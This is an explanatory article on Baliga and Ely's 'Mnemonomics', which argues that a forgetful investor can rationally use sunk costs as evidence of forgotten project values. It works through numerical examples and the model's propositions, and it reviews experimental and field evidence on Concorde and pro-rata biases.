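# Sunk costs as a substitute for memory: Baliga and Ely's "Mnemonomics"

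## Why would a forgetful agent take past spending into account?

A sunk cost is one that someone has already paid and cannot recover. Economics courses teach students to ignore such costs when deciding what to do next, and economists call it the sunk cost fallacy when people take them into account. In *Mnemonomics*, published in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* in November 2011, Sandeep Baliga and Jeffrey Ely of Northwestern University argue that a rational agent should consider sunk costs if they remember what a project cost to start but have forgotten why it looked worth starting. For such an agent, the past cost is evidence about the forgotten reasons.

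### The standard argument

Every introductory economics course teaches students to ignore sunk costs, according to Conversable Economist's *Sunk Costs* (2011), a blog post that presented Baliga and Ely's paper as an exception to the rule. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Sunk Costs* illustrates the rule with a car owner who has just paid $250 for new brake pads and then discovers that the whole brake system is defective. Replacing the system costs $1,500, while selling the car and buying a comparable one with sound brakes costs $1,600. An owner who adds the $250 to the cost of the repair gets $1,750 and mistakenly buys the other car. The $250 is gone either way, so the owner should compare $1,500 with $1,600 and choose the repair.

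In *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, the philosopher Ryan Doody gives a simpler case. Someone paid $100 for an opera ticket two weeks ago and tonight would rather stay at home. They would most like to be at home with the $100 still in hand, but nothing they can choose now will bring the money back. The lost money alone doesn't justify going to the opera, but Doody defends some people who go anyway on the ground that they may reasonably care how their choices look to others.

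In Baliga and Ely's setting, a project needs two payments. The agent first learns the initiation cost, *c*1, and forms an estimate, *X*, of the finished project's value. If the agent starts, it pays *c*1 and then learns the completion cost, *c*2. Finishing yields *X* − *c*1 − *c*2, and abandoning the project yields −*c*1. The standard argument for ignoring sunk costs compares these two payoffs. Their difference is *X* − *c*2, which does not depend on *c*1, so the agent should finish whenever *c*2 is no more than *X*.

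The initiation cost still matters before the agent pays it. As the Macmillan chapter states, an owner who had known from the start that the repairs would come to $1,750 should have bought the other car. A sensible agent weighs *c*1 against *X* when deciding whether to start, so its decision to start at that cost reveals something about what *X* was.

### The cost as a record of forgotten reasons

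The subtraction also assumes that the agent still knows *X*. Philosophers who discuss sunk costs often set aside cases in which it doesn't, or in which the past helps predict the future in some other way. Kauppinen does so in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* with the example of a dieter whose earlier diets failed. The dieter has good reason to expect the next diet to fail too, but only because the earlier failures help to predict it. Baliga and Ely base their whole argument on this informational use of the past. They accept that *c*1 makes no difference to the gain from finishing a project of known value, but argue that it can change the agent's best guess about a value it no longer knows.

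One of Baliga and Ely's examples is a property developer who begins an apartment complex after gathering information about the local housing market, maintenance costs and alternative investments. A year later the project threatens to run over budget. The developer has paperwork for every expense so far, but he never wrote down much of what he knew about the returns. Their other example is a PhD student who never wrote down why he wanted to go to graduate school. When he has to decide whether to stay another year, the clearest fact he has is that he has already spent five. Baliga put the student's reasoning this way in an article that Quartz republished from the Kellogg School of Management: "It cost me this much time and money, so it must be important." This is a rough but usable inference if the student really has forgotten his motives, even though the textbook rule treats it as a fallacy.

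The inference depends on somebody having chosen to pay. In Doody's variant of the opera story, which he uses to explain when people feel pressure to carry on, a customer goes to the ticket booth only to change a $1,000 bill, and the clerk mistakenly hands over an opera ticket in place of one of the $100 bills. This customer is out $100, just like someone who bought a ticket on purpose, but we can't infer from the loss whether the customer ever wanted to see the opera. Similarly, *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021) points out that an unexpected cost that arrives after the decision to invest is unrelated to what the agent knew when deciding. So if the PhD student enrolled expecting to take three years, the other two of his five years are not evidence of how much he wanted the degree at the outset.

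The LessWrong post *Proxy measures, sunk costs, and Chesterton's fence* makes much the same case informally, arguing that past costs stand in for past estimates of value, which may rest on information since lost. One reader replied that this works only if the past self knew more than the present one, whereas in the usual sunk cost story the person has learned something that makes the original investment look bad. The reply is right about the usual story, but Baliga and Ely's agent has both learned *c*2 and forgotten *X* by the second decision, and the past cost can help only with *X*.

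Past spending can be a reason to continue or to stop, depending on the project. Suppose an oil company has spent heavily on wells that turned out dry. Its willingness to pay so much suggests that the original forecast was very good, which is a reason to continue. Baliga and Ely call this the Concorde effect. Biologists had already used that name for continuing to invest in a losing project, because Britain and France kept funding the supersonic airliner after it was clear that it would lose money. But expensive drilling may also suggest that extraction will be expensive, which is a reason to stop. This is the pro-rata effect, named after firms' practice of spreading part of their sunk costs over the price of each unit they sell. The car owner who adds $250 to the repair bill shows this effect. Baliga and Ely say an agent has a sunk cost bias if its probability of completing projects of the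 same value *X* depends on what they cost to start.

Game theorists say that a decision problem has imperfect recall when the agent forgets information it once had. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, set out several ways to interpret a strategy in such problems. The subtitle of Baliga and Ely's paper describes the sunk cost fallacy as a "memory kludge". Ely (2011), in *Kludged*, defines a kludge as something that compensates for a basic flaw in a design without removing it. In this case the flaw is forgetting, and the agent compensates by taking past costs into account.

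### Three agents and the same projects

Baliga and Ely gave laboratory volunteers a simplified problem whose numbers show the size of the benefit. A finished project has a value *X* of 7 or 12. Starting it costs *c*1, which is 1 or 6, and finishing it costs a further *c*2, which is 1 or 10. The two amounts in each pair are equally likely, and the three quantities are independent. A high initiation cost therefore doesn't indicate a poor project, and only the Concorde effect can arise. The paper works out the best choices. The average payoffs below were calculated for this report from the paper's parameters, and they count a project that the agent declines as zero.

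Take first an agent that remembers *X*. If *X* is 12, it finishes at either completion cost. The average completion cost is 5.5, so the project is worth 12 − 5.5 = 6.5 before the initiation cost. If *X* is 7, the agent finishes when *c*2 is 1, for a gain of 6, and stops when *c*2 is 10, because finishing would lose 3. That makes the project worth ½ × 6 = 3. The agent now subtracts the initiation cost to decide what to start:

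- With *X* = 12 and *c*1 = 1, starting brings 6.5 − 1 = 5.5.
- With *X* = 12 and *c*1 = 6, it brings 6.5 − 6 = 0.5.
- With *X* = 7 and *c*1 = 1, it brings 3 − 1 = 2.
- With *X* = 7 and *c*1 = 6, it would bring 3 − 6 = −3, so the agent declines and gets 0.

Each combination occurs a quarter of the time, so the average is (5.5 + 0.5 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 2.00 per project offered. No agent can do better with these projects.

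Now suppose the agent forgets *X* between the two decisions but keeps a record of *c*1. Forgetting can matter only when *c*2 is 10, because when *c*2 is 1, both possible values of *X* exceed it and the agent should finish either way.

Suppose the record shows that the agent paid 6. It would not have paid that for a project worth 7, because it would only have broken even with the low completion cost (7 − 6 − 1 = 0) and would have lost money with the high one, whether or not it finished. So the agent can infer that the project must be worth 12, the value it had forgotten, and that paying 10 to finish it gains 2.

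This reasoning is somewhat circular, but harmlessly so. Starting a project with *X* = 12 and *c*1 = 6 is worthwhile only because the agent expects to finish it. If it were going to stop at *c*2 = 10, starting would bring ½ × (12 − 1) − 6 = −0.5 on average. Since the agent will draw the right conclusion from having spent 6, it will finish whatever *c*2 is, and starting brings 12 − 6 − 5.5 = 0.5 on average.

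If the record shows a payment of 1, the agent learns nothing, because it would have started either kind of project at that price. Its best estimate of *X* is (7 + 12) / 2 = 9.5, which is less than 10, so it stops. This is the right decision when *X* is 7, and the project still brings 2 on average. When *X* is 12, stopping is a mistake that the agent cannot detect, and it reduces the project's average return from 5.5 to ½ × (12 − 1) − 1 = 4.5. The overall average is (4.5 + 0.5 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 1.75.

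The remaining agent forgets *X* and cannot use *c*1 at the second decision either, perhaps because it lost the receipts, or because it follows the textbook rule and refuses to look at them. It still knows both numbers when it decides whether to start, but later it needs a single policy for *c*2 = 10 that covers every project it has begun. If it always finishes, it wastes money on cheap projects worth 7, which then bring only 7 − 1 − 5.5 = 0.5. If it always stops, it loses part of the value of cheap projects worth 12, and the expensive ones are no longer worth starting. With these numbers the two policies have the same expected payoff, 6.5 / 4 = 1.625. Tossing a fair coin each time is worse, at about 1.56.

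| Value *X* | Initiation cost *c*1 | Remembers *X* | Forgets *X*, uses *c*1 | Uses neither, always finishes | Uses neither, stops at *c*2 = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **2.00** | **1.75** | **1.625** | **1.625** |

Forgetting *X* lowers the agent's payoff by 0.375 per project if it has no other information. Using the initiation cost recovers 0.125 of that, or a third, because the agent can finish at *c*2 = 10 after paying 6 and stop after paying 1. The remaining 0.25 is all lost on projects that are worth 12 and have an initiation cost of 1. These make up a quarter of the offers, half of them turn out to have the high completion cost, and the agent forgoes a gain of 2 each time it stops.

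An observer who knew the true values would call this agent biased, because it completes all the projects worth 12 that cost 6 to start, but only half of the projects worth 12 that cost 1. This is a sunk cost bias in the Concorde direction by Baliga and Ely's definition, but no agent with the same memory could earn more from these projects.

Taking past spending into account stops helping once the agent knows *X*. The agent should then spend another 10 on a project worth 12 but not on one worth 7, whether the project cost 1 or 6 to start. In the Quartz article, Baliga called this a theory of the "second best", because remembering more is always better and someone who remembers enough doesn't need the fallacy. If an agent that remembers *X* adopted the forgetful agent's policy, it would abandon projects it knew to be worth 12 because they had cost only 1 to start, and its average would fall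 from 2.00 to 1.75.

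## How does the model work, and when does a high past cost favour stopping?

The projects in the three-agent example had only two possible values, and the expensive ones were as good on average as the cheap ones. Baliga and Ely analyse a general model in which values and costs can be any non-negative amounts and expensive projects may be worse on average. In this model, a high past cost can favour either finishing or stopping, depending on how closely cost and value are related.

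### Timing and information

The timing and payoffs are the same as before. The investor knows *X* and *c*1 when it decides whether to start, and learns *c*2 only after paying *c*1. It is risk-neutral, so it cares only about its average payoff, and it knows from the outset how likely each value and cost is. *F*(*t*) is the probability that *c*2 is at most *t*. Baliga and Ely assume that *c*2 is independent of both *X* and *c*1, so the initiation cost doesn't help predict the completion cost. Any long-run operating costs are included in *X*, which is an estimate of profit. In the oil example, if high drilling costs are a sign of high extraction costs, they lower *X* but don't change *c*2.

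An investor with full memory finishes whenever *c*2 is at most *X*. It does so with probability *F*(*X*), and when it does, it pays E(*c*2 | *c*2 ≤ *X*) on average, which is the mean of *c*2 over the cases where *c*2 is no more than *X*. Starting is therefore worthwhile if

*F*(*X*) × [*X* − E(*c*2 | *c*2 ≤ *X*)] ≥ *c*1.

For the project worth 7 in the earlier example, the left-hand side is again 3. The rule in the published article differs slightly and would give 2.5, because it deducts the average completion cost in full even though the investor pays that cost only on finishing the project. This slip has no consequences, because Baliga and Ely's later equations weight the cost correctly.

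### Two thresholds that depend on each other

If the investor forgets *X* but remembers *c*1, its best estimate of *X* at the second decision is the average value of the projects it would have started at that cost. It should finish if *c*2 is no higher than this average, which is the completion threshold *t*. The threshold is the same for every project with the same initiation cost, because the investor can no longer tell those projects apart.

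The decision to start also follows a threshold. Since the investor will finish with probability *F*(*t*) whatever the project is worth, each extra unit of *X* adds *F*(*t*) to the payoff from starting. If one project is worth starting, so is every more valuable project with the same initiation cost. Starting brings *F*(*t*) × [*X* − E(*c*2 | *c*2 ≤ *t*)] − *c*1, and the start threshold *s* is the value of *X* at which this is zero. The two conditions are

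*s* = *c*1 / *F*(*t*) + E(*c*2 | *c*2 ≤ *t*)

*t* = E(*X* | *X* ≥ *s*).

The term *c*1 / *F*(*t*) is the initiation cost per finished project. An investor that finishes half of what it starts pays *c*1 twice for each project it completes.

The three-agent example satisfies both conditions. After a payment of 6, the forgetful agent values the project at 12 and finishes whether the remaining cost is high or low, so the start threshold is 6 + 5.5 = 11.5. Only projects worth 12 pass it, which matches the agent's estimate. After a payment of 1, the agent values the project at 9.5 and finishes only if the remaining cost is low, so the start threshold is 1 / ½ + 1 = 3. Both kinds of project pass, and their average value is 9.5, which again matches the estimate.

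When the started projects differ in value, their average value is above the lowest, so *t* is higher than *s*. The investor therefore pays more to finish a weak project than the project is worth when *c*2 lies between *X* and *t*, and when *c*2 lies between *t* and *X*, it abandons a strong project that it should finish. These mistakes make starting less attractive than it would be with full memory, so a forgetful investor is also choosier about what it starts.

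### The best plan is an equilibrium between two selves

Each condition takes the other decision as given. Together they describe an equilibrium between an earlier self, who decides whether to start, and a later self, who decides whether to finish, where neither self can raise the expected payoff by changing only their own decision. Baliga and Ely state in Proposition 1 that the plan with the highest expected payoff is always such an equilibrium.

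This needs a proof because people who forget may not want to follow the plan that was best at the outset. In a well-known puzzle, an absent-minded driver who cannot tell two exits apart may want to abandon the best plan on reaching one of them. The argument is simpler here because Baliga and Ely's investor makes the completion decision at most once per project. The plan's payoff is an average over the situations the later self might face, which differ in what that self remembers and learns, and the later self's choice cannot affect how often each situation arises. If a different choice did better in one situation, switching to it would raise the average, so the original plan would not have been the best. The same reasoning applies to the earlier self, with the later self's decisions held fixed.

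Piccione and Rubinstein proved a similar result for decision problems with imperfect recall. But they also considered a stricter test, which is whether someone partway through a plan would like to change the rest of it, including later decisions. The forgetful agent in the three-agent example fails this test. When it sees a project that is worth 12 and costs 1 to start, it would like its later self to finish even if *c*2 is 10, because that would raise the project's return from 4.5 to 5.5. But it has no way to tell its later self this, and a rule to finish every project that was cheap to start would gain 1 on those worth 12 but lose 1.5 on those worth 7. So Baliga and Ely are right that neither self would change its own part of the plan, but the earlier self may still wish that the later one knew more.

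The converse of Proposition 1 is false, since an equilibrium need not be the best plan. For example, if the later self would stop projects that cost 6 to start when *c*2 = 10, the start threshold is 6 / ½ + 1 = 13, so the earlier self declines even the projects worth 12. Since nobody ever starts a project at this cost, the later self has no evidence against believing that such a project is equally likely to be worth 7 or 12, and stopping is correct given that belief. Neither self can do better by changing only its own choice, but the agent gets 0 from projects worth 12 that could have brought 0.5.

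Such losses can be much larger. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, describe a player who chooses left or right twice and forgets the first choice before making the second. Going right both times pays 2, going left both times pays 1, and a mismatch pays nothing. Going left twice is an equilibrium, however large the reward for going right twice. So in Baliga and Ely's model, if the two threshold conditions have several solutions, the investor has to compare their payoffs.

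### Why a higher initiation cost leads to more completion

If *X* and *c*1 are independent, as in the three-agent example, a higher initiation cost makes completion more likely, even among projects of the same value (Proposition 2). This is the Concorde effect. It arises because an investor facing a higher *c*1 starts only better projects and, remembering this later, is willing to pay more to finish them.

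This is hard to prove because the thresholds influence each other. A higher *c*1 raises the start threshold for any given *t*, but *t* then changes too, and the conditions may have several solutions. At some of them, a higher *c*1 goes with a lower completion threshold. A solution can also disappear as *c*1 rises, forcing the investor to jump to another. Baliga and Ely avoid these problems by comparing whole plans.

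Suppose a strict plan starts 40% of the projects on offer and a looser plan starts 60%. If the initiation cost *c*1 rises by 1, the average payoff falls by 0.4 under the strict plan and by 0.6 under the looser one. If the strict plan was at least as good before the rise, it is better afterwards. The best start threshold therefore cannot fall when *c*1 rises. The completion threshold is the average value of all projects above the start threshold, so it cannot fall either.

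It remains to show that the completion threshold *t* rises rather than staying the same. If *t* stayed the same, the start threshold *s* would too. But then *s* = *c*1 / *F*(*t*) + E(*c*2 | *c*2 ≤ *t*) could not hold for two different values of *c*1. So *t* must rise, which raises the probability of finishing.

The published proof contains a misprint at the central step. The probability of starting is 1 − *G*(*s*), where *G* is the distribution function of *X*, but the journal version has 1 − *g*(*s*), where *g* is the density. A density need not rise with *s*, so the comparison of the two plans does not follow from the printed formula. Baliga and Ely's March 2009 draft has the correct 1 − *G*, and the proposition still holds.

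Exponential distributions, in which small amounts are common and large ones increasingly rare, make it possible to calculate the size of the effect. Let *c*2 have a mean of 1 and *X* a mean of *m*. The average of an exponential variable above any cut-off is the cut-off plus the mean, so *t* = *s* + *m*. Substituting this into the condition for starting gives

*t* = 1 + *c*1 + *m* − (1 + *m*)e^(−*t*).

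This equation has exactly one positive solution, so we don't need to choose between equilibria. With *m* = 1, raising *c*1 from 0.25 to 1 raises the completion threshold from 1.97 to 2.89. The investor finishes 86% of the projects it starts at the lower cost and 94% of those it starts at the higher cost. With full memory, it would finish a project worth 2 about 86% of the time at either cost.

### Naive investors and patchy memories

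The investor described so far foresees that it will forget *X*. Baliga and Ely also consider a naive investor who expects to finish everything it starts. Its start threshold is *c*1 + E(*c*2), which rises with *c*1. When it must decide whether to finish, it realises that it has forgotten *X* and was naive, and it works out the average value of the projects that passed this threshold. The Concorde effect follows directly, because the start threshold no longer depends on the completion threshold. The same is true of an investor who wrongly expects to remember *X*.

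In the exponential case with *m* = 1 and *c*1 = 1, these differences barely change the completion threshold. It is 2.89 for the investor that foresees that it will forget, 3 for the one that expects to finish everything and about 2.84 for the one that expects to remember.

In another variation, memory fails only some of the time. The investor later remembers both *X* and *c*1, only one of them, or neither, each with some fixed probability. The initiation cost affects the decision to finish only when the investor has forgotten *X* and still remembers *c*1, because an investor who remembers *X* doesn't need *c*1. The proof carries over because a rise in *c*1 still lowers each plan's expected payoff by the size of the rise times the probability of starting.

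The model is harder to analyse if the investor remembers *c*1 only roughly. The investor's decision after one initiation cost then depends on which projects it would have started at other, similar costs, so Baliga and Ely can no longer treat each cost separately. They say that even a very noisy memory of *c*1 is useful as long as the memory of *X* is imperfect, but they do not establish whether it favours finishing or stopping.

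### When expensive projects are worse projects

The analysis so far assumed that expensive projects are as good on average as cheap ones. To drop this assumption, Baliga and Ely use affiliation, a concept from auction theory. Milgrom and Weber (1982) used it in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* for bidders whose estimates of an object's value tend to be high or low together. Baliga and Ely assume that *c*1 and −*X* are affiliated, so high costs tend to go with low values.

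Affiliation means that, for any low and high initiation cost, the ratio of the frequency of *X* at the low cost to its frequency at the high cost never falls as *X* rises. Independence is the special case in which the ratio is always 1. Affiliation is stronger than negative correlation, and this stronger condition is required because the investor cares about the average value of the projects *above its start threshold*. Under affiliation, that average is never higher for expensive projects than for cheap ones, wherever the threshold lies.

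A rise in the initiation cost *c*1 now has two effects, which Proposition 3 separates. If the cost rises while the distribution of *X* stays the same, the completion threshold goes up, as in Proposition 2. If the distribution of *X* then worsens to match the new cost, Proposition 3 states that the threshold falls or stays unchanged, which is the pro-rata effect. The investor has a Concorde bias if the first effect is larger and a pro-rata bias if the second is larger.

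The proof that a worse distribution lowers the completion threshold *t* starts by comparing the payoffs from different values of *t* at each value of *X*, with the start threshold adjusted to suit each *t*. The payoff is zero up to the start threshold and then rises in a straight line with slope *F*(*t*). A higher *t* makes the line steeper because the investor finishes more often. If a higher *t* also lets the investor start at a lower value, its payoff is never worse, and we can discard the lower *t*. Among the remaining thresholds, a higher *t* does worse on weak projects and better on strong ones, and any two payoff lines cross only once. Making strong projects rarer therefore favours a lower *t*. Baliga and Ely make this step precise with a theorem by the economist Susan Athey about functions that cross once.

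### An example in which the bias changes direction

To show that either effect can win, Baliga and Ely use the exponential distributions again, but now let the mean of *X* be 1/*c*1. A project that costs 0.5 to start is worth 2 on average, while one that costs 2 is worth only 0.5. Putting *m* = 1/*c*1 into the earlier equation gives

*t* = 1 + *c*1 + 1/*c*1 − (1 + 1/*c*1)e^(−*t*).

Baliga and Ely plot the solution as a U-shaped curve. The figures in the table were calculated for this report from the equation. The last two columns, which have no equivalent in the article, are derived from the thresholds and the exponential distributions.

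| Initiation cost *c*1 | Average value of *X* | Start threshold | Completion threshold | Share of projects started | Share of started projects finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.22 | 5.22 | 74% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.40 | 3.40 | 50% | 96.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.89 | 2.89 | 15% | 94.4% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.95 | 3.45 | 0.3% | 96.8% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 6.00 | 6.20 | about 1 in 10 trillion | 99.8% |

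As *c*1 rises from 0.25 to 1, the completion threshold falls, so the investor has a pro-rata bias. As *c*1 rises above 1, the threshold rises again, so the investor has a Concorde bias.

Proposition 3 explains the turn. If the cost rose from 0.5 to 1 and the average value stayed at 2, the completion threshold would rise from 3.40 to 3.94. But the average value drops to 1, which lowers the threshold to 2.89. The Concorde effect is much larger between costs of 2 and 5, where the higher cost alone would raise the threshold from 3.45 to 6.50. The average value is already low at these costs, so it falls only from 0.5 to 0.2, which brings the threshold back only to 6.20.

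Baliga and Ely suggest that the rising part of the curve applies to very large projects such as supersonic airliners. This is hard to accept for the example as it stands, because the investor starts so few large projects. The curve starts to rise at an initiation cost of about 0.97, where the investor declines about 84% of the projects it is offered. At a cost of 2 it starts roughly one project in 370, and at a cost of 5 practically none. The Concorde bias in this example therefore applies to projects that the investor almost never starts, while the pro-rata bias applies at the costs where it starts projects regularly.

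Behaviour also changes less than the thresholds do. As the cost rises from 0.25 to 1, the completion threshold almost halves, but the share of projects finished falls only from 99.5% to 94.4%, because completion costs above 2.89 are rare.

These limits come from tying the average value so tightly to 1/*c*1. With the average value fixed at 1, the Concorde effect appears at costs where the investor still starts many projects. The investor starts 38% of projects at a cost of 0.25 and 15% at a cost of 1, and the completion threshold rises throughout.

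## Do people behave this way when their memory is limited?

Baliga and Ely tested the theory on students, using the projects from the three-agent example. They predicted that students who had forgotten a project's value *X* would be more likely to finish it if it had cost more to start. The students were slightly more likely to do so. But when they knew *X*, so that past costs should have made no difference, they were much less likely to finish projects that had cost more to start.

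### The experiment

The participants were 100 MBA students at the Kellogg School of Management. Most were in the second quarter of their first year and had probably not yet learned the textbook rule about sunk costs. After ten practice rounds, each student considered 20 projects. For each project, the computer drew two numbers, each 7 or 12, and highlighted one as the project's value. The student also saw the initiation cost *c*1 and decided whether to start the project.

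The students made all their starting decisions before any completion decision. When a project came back, the screen showed the same two numbers without the highlighting, along with *c*1 and the completion cost *c*2. If the numbers were 7 and 12, the student had to remember which was the real value, and this was difficult after so many similar projects. If both were 12, there was nothing to remember, so Baliga and Ely used these rounds as the full-memory benchmark.

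Each student started with 140 points, worth 50 cents each, and had about a 20% chance of receiving their final total in cash. The twenty students selected received between $78 and $119.

When *c*2 was 1, the students finished 950 of 960 projects, as they should have. The table shows what they did when *c*2 was 10, along with the best policy for someone who has completely forgotten any value the screen does not reveal.

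| What the screen revealed about *X* | Initiation cost *c*1 | Projects started | Projects finished | Completion rate | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is 12 | 1 | 131 | 118 | 90% | 100% |
| It is 12 | 6 | 80 | 46 | 58% | 100% |
| It is 7 or 12 | 1 | 210 | 71 | 34% | 0% |
| It is 7 or 12 | 6 | 94 | 40 | 43% | 100% |

The first two rows show a strong pro-rata bias. All these projects were worth finishing, yet the students abandoned 42% of the ones that had cost 6 to start. They may have asked whether the whole project would make a profit. It makes 1 if the initiation cost was 1 (12 − 1 − 10 = 1) and loses 4 if it was 6 (12 − 6 − 10 = −4). But abandoning the more expensive project loses 6, so finishing it is still better.

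### How strong is the evidence for a Concorde effect?

When students had forgotten *X*, the completion rate rose with the initiation cost, from 34% to 43%, but this difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.183). If the initiation cost had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time.

Baliga and Ely's main estimate of the Concorde effect is much larger, at 41 percentage points, and highly significant. They obtain it by comparing the rise of 9 points when *X* was forgotten with the fall of 33 points when it was known. This assumes that the pro-rata bias is equally strong in both conditions. If it is, then without the Concorde effect the students would have finished only about 1% (34 − 33) of the expensive projects whose value they had forgotten, so the effect accounts for nearly all of the 43% they did finish.

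One reason to doubt this assumption is that the students may have judged each project by its overall profit. If so, the bias appeared in the full-memory rounds because raising *c*1 from 1 to 6 turned a profit into a loss. But a student who has forgotten *X* and values the project at 9.5 expects a loss at either cost, since even the cheaper project brings 9.5 − 1 − 10 = −1.5. That student would stop both projects, so there would be no pro-rata difference to correct for. The 41 points are good evidence that the initiation cost had different effects in the two conditions, but we can't tell from them how much of the difference was due to forgetting.

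Baliga and Ely's second approach avoids the subtraction. They look only at students who always finished when they knew that *X* was 12 and *c*2 was 10. When these students had forgotten *X*, they finished 32% of the cheap projects and a reported 50% of the expensive ones (*p* = 0.059). The article gives the count for the expensive projects as 21 out of 44, which is 48%. That count may be a misprint, since the reported gap of 18 points matches 22 out of 44. Baliga and Ely's public data should settle this.

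The filter is also loose, because a student who had met the full-memory case only with *c*1 = 1 could pass it without facing the choice that reveals a pro-rata bias. If such students had the bias, they would probably have made the Concorde effect harder to detect.

The last analysis compares the shares of cheap and expensive projects that each student finished. It covers the 21 students from this subgroup who had forgotten *X* for projects of both kinds. Nine finished a larger share of the expensive projects, two finished a larger share of the cheap ones, and ten showed no difference. The average difference was 29 percentage points. Baliga and Ely report a binomial test significant at the 3.3% level, but that figure is one-sided, counting only results in the predicted direction. The two-sided figure is 6.5%.

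Baliga and Ely's March 2009 draft contains the 41-point estimate but not the two later analyses. Those analyses reuse part of the same data, so they don't independently confirm the estimate. All three results point towards a Concorde effect, but the evidence from the two that don't depend on the subtraction is borderline.

The students were also far from the best policy, which was never to finish a cheap project and always to finish an expensive one. They finished 34% of the cheap projects and 43% of the expensive ones, and only three of the 21 students in the last analysis followed the best policy exactly. Weak incentives may explain some of the mistakes. Finishing a cheap project of unknown value loses 0.5 points on average, or about 5 cents after allowing for the 20% chance of payment.

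Stopping an expensive project was a bigger mistake, because it gave up 2 points if the project was worth 12. Students didn't need to be certain that *X* was 12, since finishing does at least as well as stopping on average if the chance of that is at least 60%. They may have doubted that they had started only projects worth 12 after seeing a cost of 6. If they had in fact started many worth 7 at that cost, their doubts were reasonable.

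A vague memory of *X* could also have produced the rise from 34% to 43%. Sensible students start expensive projects only when they are worth 12, so anyone who half-remembers the values will finish more of the expensive projects without inferring anything from the cost. But Baliga and Ely found that completion decisions in these rounds were uncorrelated with information the students saw only at the first stage, which suggests that the students had forgotten it.

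### A default habit

The theory doesn't predict the pro-rata bias in the full-memory rounds. Baliga and Ely suggest that people bring this bias with them as a habit. If a large past cost usually signals a cost overrun, people may learn to abandon expensive projects and then do so even where it makes no sense. To explain the reversal under limited memory, Baliga and Ely draw on Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein's work on "fast and frugal" rules of thumb, in which people use a default rule until something unfamiliar, such as the artificial memory problem, makes them look for one that fits better.

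This explanation of the reversal could be true, but it isn't in the 2009 draft, and Baliga and Ely acknowledge that it goes well beyond their model. If either bias can be a habit, the theory can fit almost any result, so it is testable only if it predicts which habit people will use. For example, experimenters could first have one group practice on projects where a high initiation cost signals a poor value, and another on projects where it signals nothing. The first group should then show a stronger pro-rata bias when *X* is known.

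Two other changes would test the role of memory more directly. Experimenters could show all students the numbers 7 and 12 in every round and highlight the real value again at the completion stage for only half of them, so that the screens differ only in that reminder. They could also let a computer start some projects at random. The initiation cost of those projects would give no information about *X*, so the Concorde effect should disappear.

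### Paid choices and hypothetical ones

The pro-rata bias in the full-memory rounds now seems less likely to be peculiar to one experiment. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022) gave participants a two-stage investment task with real money. The more participants had invested at first, the less likely they were to continue. With hypothetical scenarios, the researchers found the usual Concorde bias. In an earlier version of the paper, *Still in search of the sunk cost bias*, they report that they varied both the size of the first investment and the investor's responsibility for it.

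Negrini and colleagues argue that loss aversion could explain the result, as could risk aversion if people judge the project separately from the rest of their money. Either could also explain Baliga and Ely's full-memory results without requiring a habit learned from cost overruns.

Older evidence is mixed too. Baliga and Ely cite a 1990 survey in which petroleum geologists were less willing to keep exploring after more dry wells, though dry wells are also evidence that the site is poor. They also cite a 1991 experiment with lottery tickets in which the sunk cost effect almost vanished once the researchers made it obvious that the cost was sunk. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* lists studies that found sunk cost effects in business, professional sport and auctions, and several that found none.

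Much of the evidence for a general Concorde bias comes from hypothetical scenarios, and people respond to these inconsistently. Białek and Biesiada (2025), in *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes*, gave well-known scenarios to 395 people in two experiments. In one scenario, the president of an airline must decide whether to finish developing a plane after a competitor has launched a better one. In another, someone has paid for two ski trips on the same weekend and expects to enjoy the cheaper one more.

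The scenarios don't seem to measure one general tendency, because people who honoured sunk costs in one did not reliably do so in the others. The internal consistency of the answers ranged from 0.14 to 0.57, while researchers usually want at least 0.7. Responses to the ski trip and the airline problem were practically uncorrelated.

One scenario in the first experiment describes a proposal for a new plane on which the company has not yet spent anything, so it may not measure a response to sunk costs. The second experiment left that scenario out and found even lower consistency. These results make it less likely that a single explanation, such as forgetting, accounts for all the behaviour that researchers call the sunk cost fallacy. There could still be an effect on average, because two scenarios can each influence many people without influencing the same people.

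### How selection can imitate a Concorde bias

Baliga and Ely point out a further problem with evidence from outside the laboratory. An observer may know what projects cost and whether investors finished them, but not what they were worth. In the three-agent example, the agent that remembers *X* starts only projects worth 12 when *c*1 is 6, but starts both kinds when *c*1 is 1. If *c*2 is 10, it finishes all the expensive projects and half of the cheap ones, so the observer would see a strong Concorde bias even though the agent has none.

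Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tried to avoid this problem in a 1985 field experiment. They sold sixty season tickets for the Ohio University Theater, randomly assigning each buyer the full price or one of two discounts. Buyers who paid the full price went to more performances than those with a discount. Arkes and Blumer concluded that people who had spent more felt more compelled to use their tickets.

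In their 2009 draft, Baliga and Ely object that the buyers came to the ticket window at different times. An early customer who got a discount could have told a friend, who then queued up hoping for one too. A friend who would buy only at a discount probably cares less about the theatre, and so would attend less often even if sunk costs had no effect. This could have happened, but the draft gives no evidence that it did. The published article keeps the general warning about selection but leaves out the story about the friend.

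Researchers have had a similar dispute over animals. In 2018, Sweis and colleagues reported that mice, rats and humans all respond to sunk costs when they wait for rewards. Rodents visited four feeding sites, where a tone signaled a delay of up to 30 seconds, and humans waited for online videos. Subjects could accept or skip each offer, and could quit after accepting. With ten seconds left to wait, they were less likely to quit if they had waited fifteen seconds than if they had waited five.

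Ott, Masset and colleagues (2021) argue in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents* that selection can produce this pattern. Their example is an economist who joins a long coffee queue only on days when she badly wants coffee. On those days she is also more likely to stay in the queue, so long waits correlate with persistence even if she ignores the time she has already spent.

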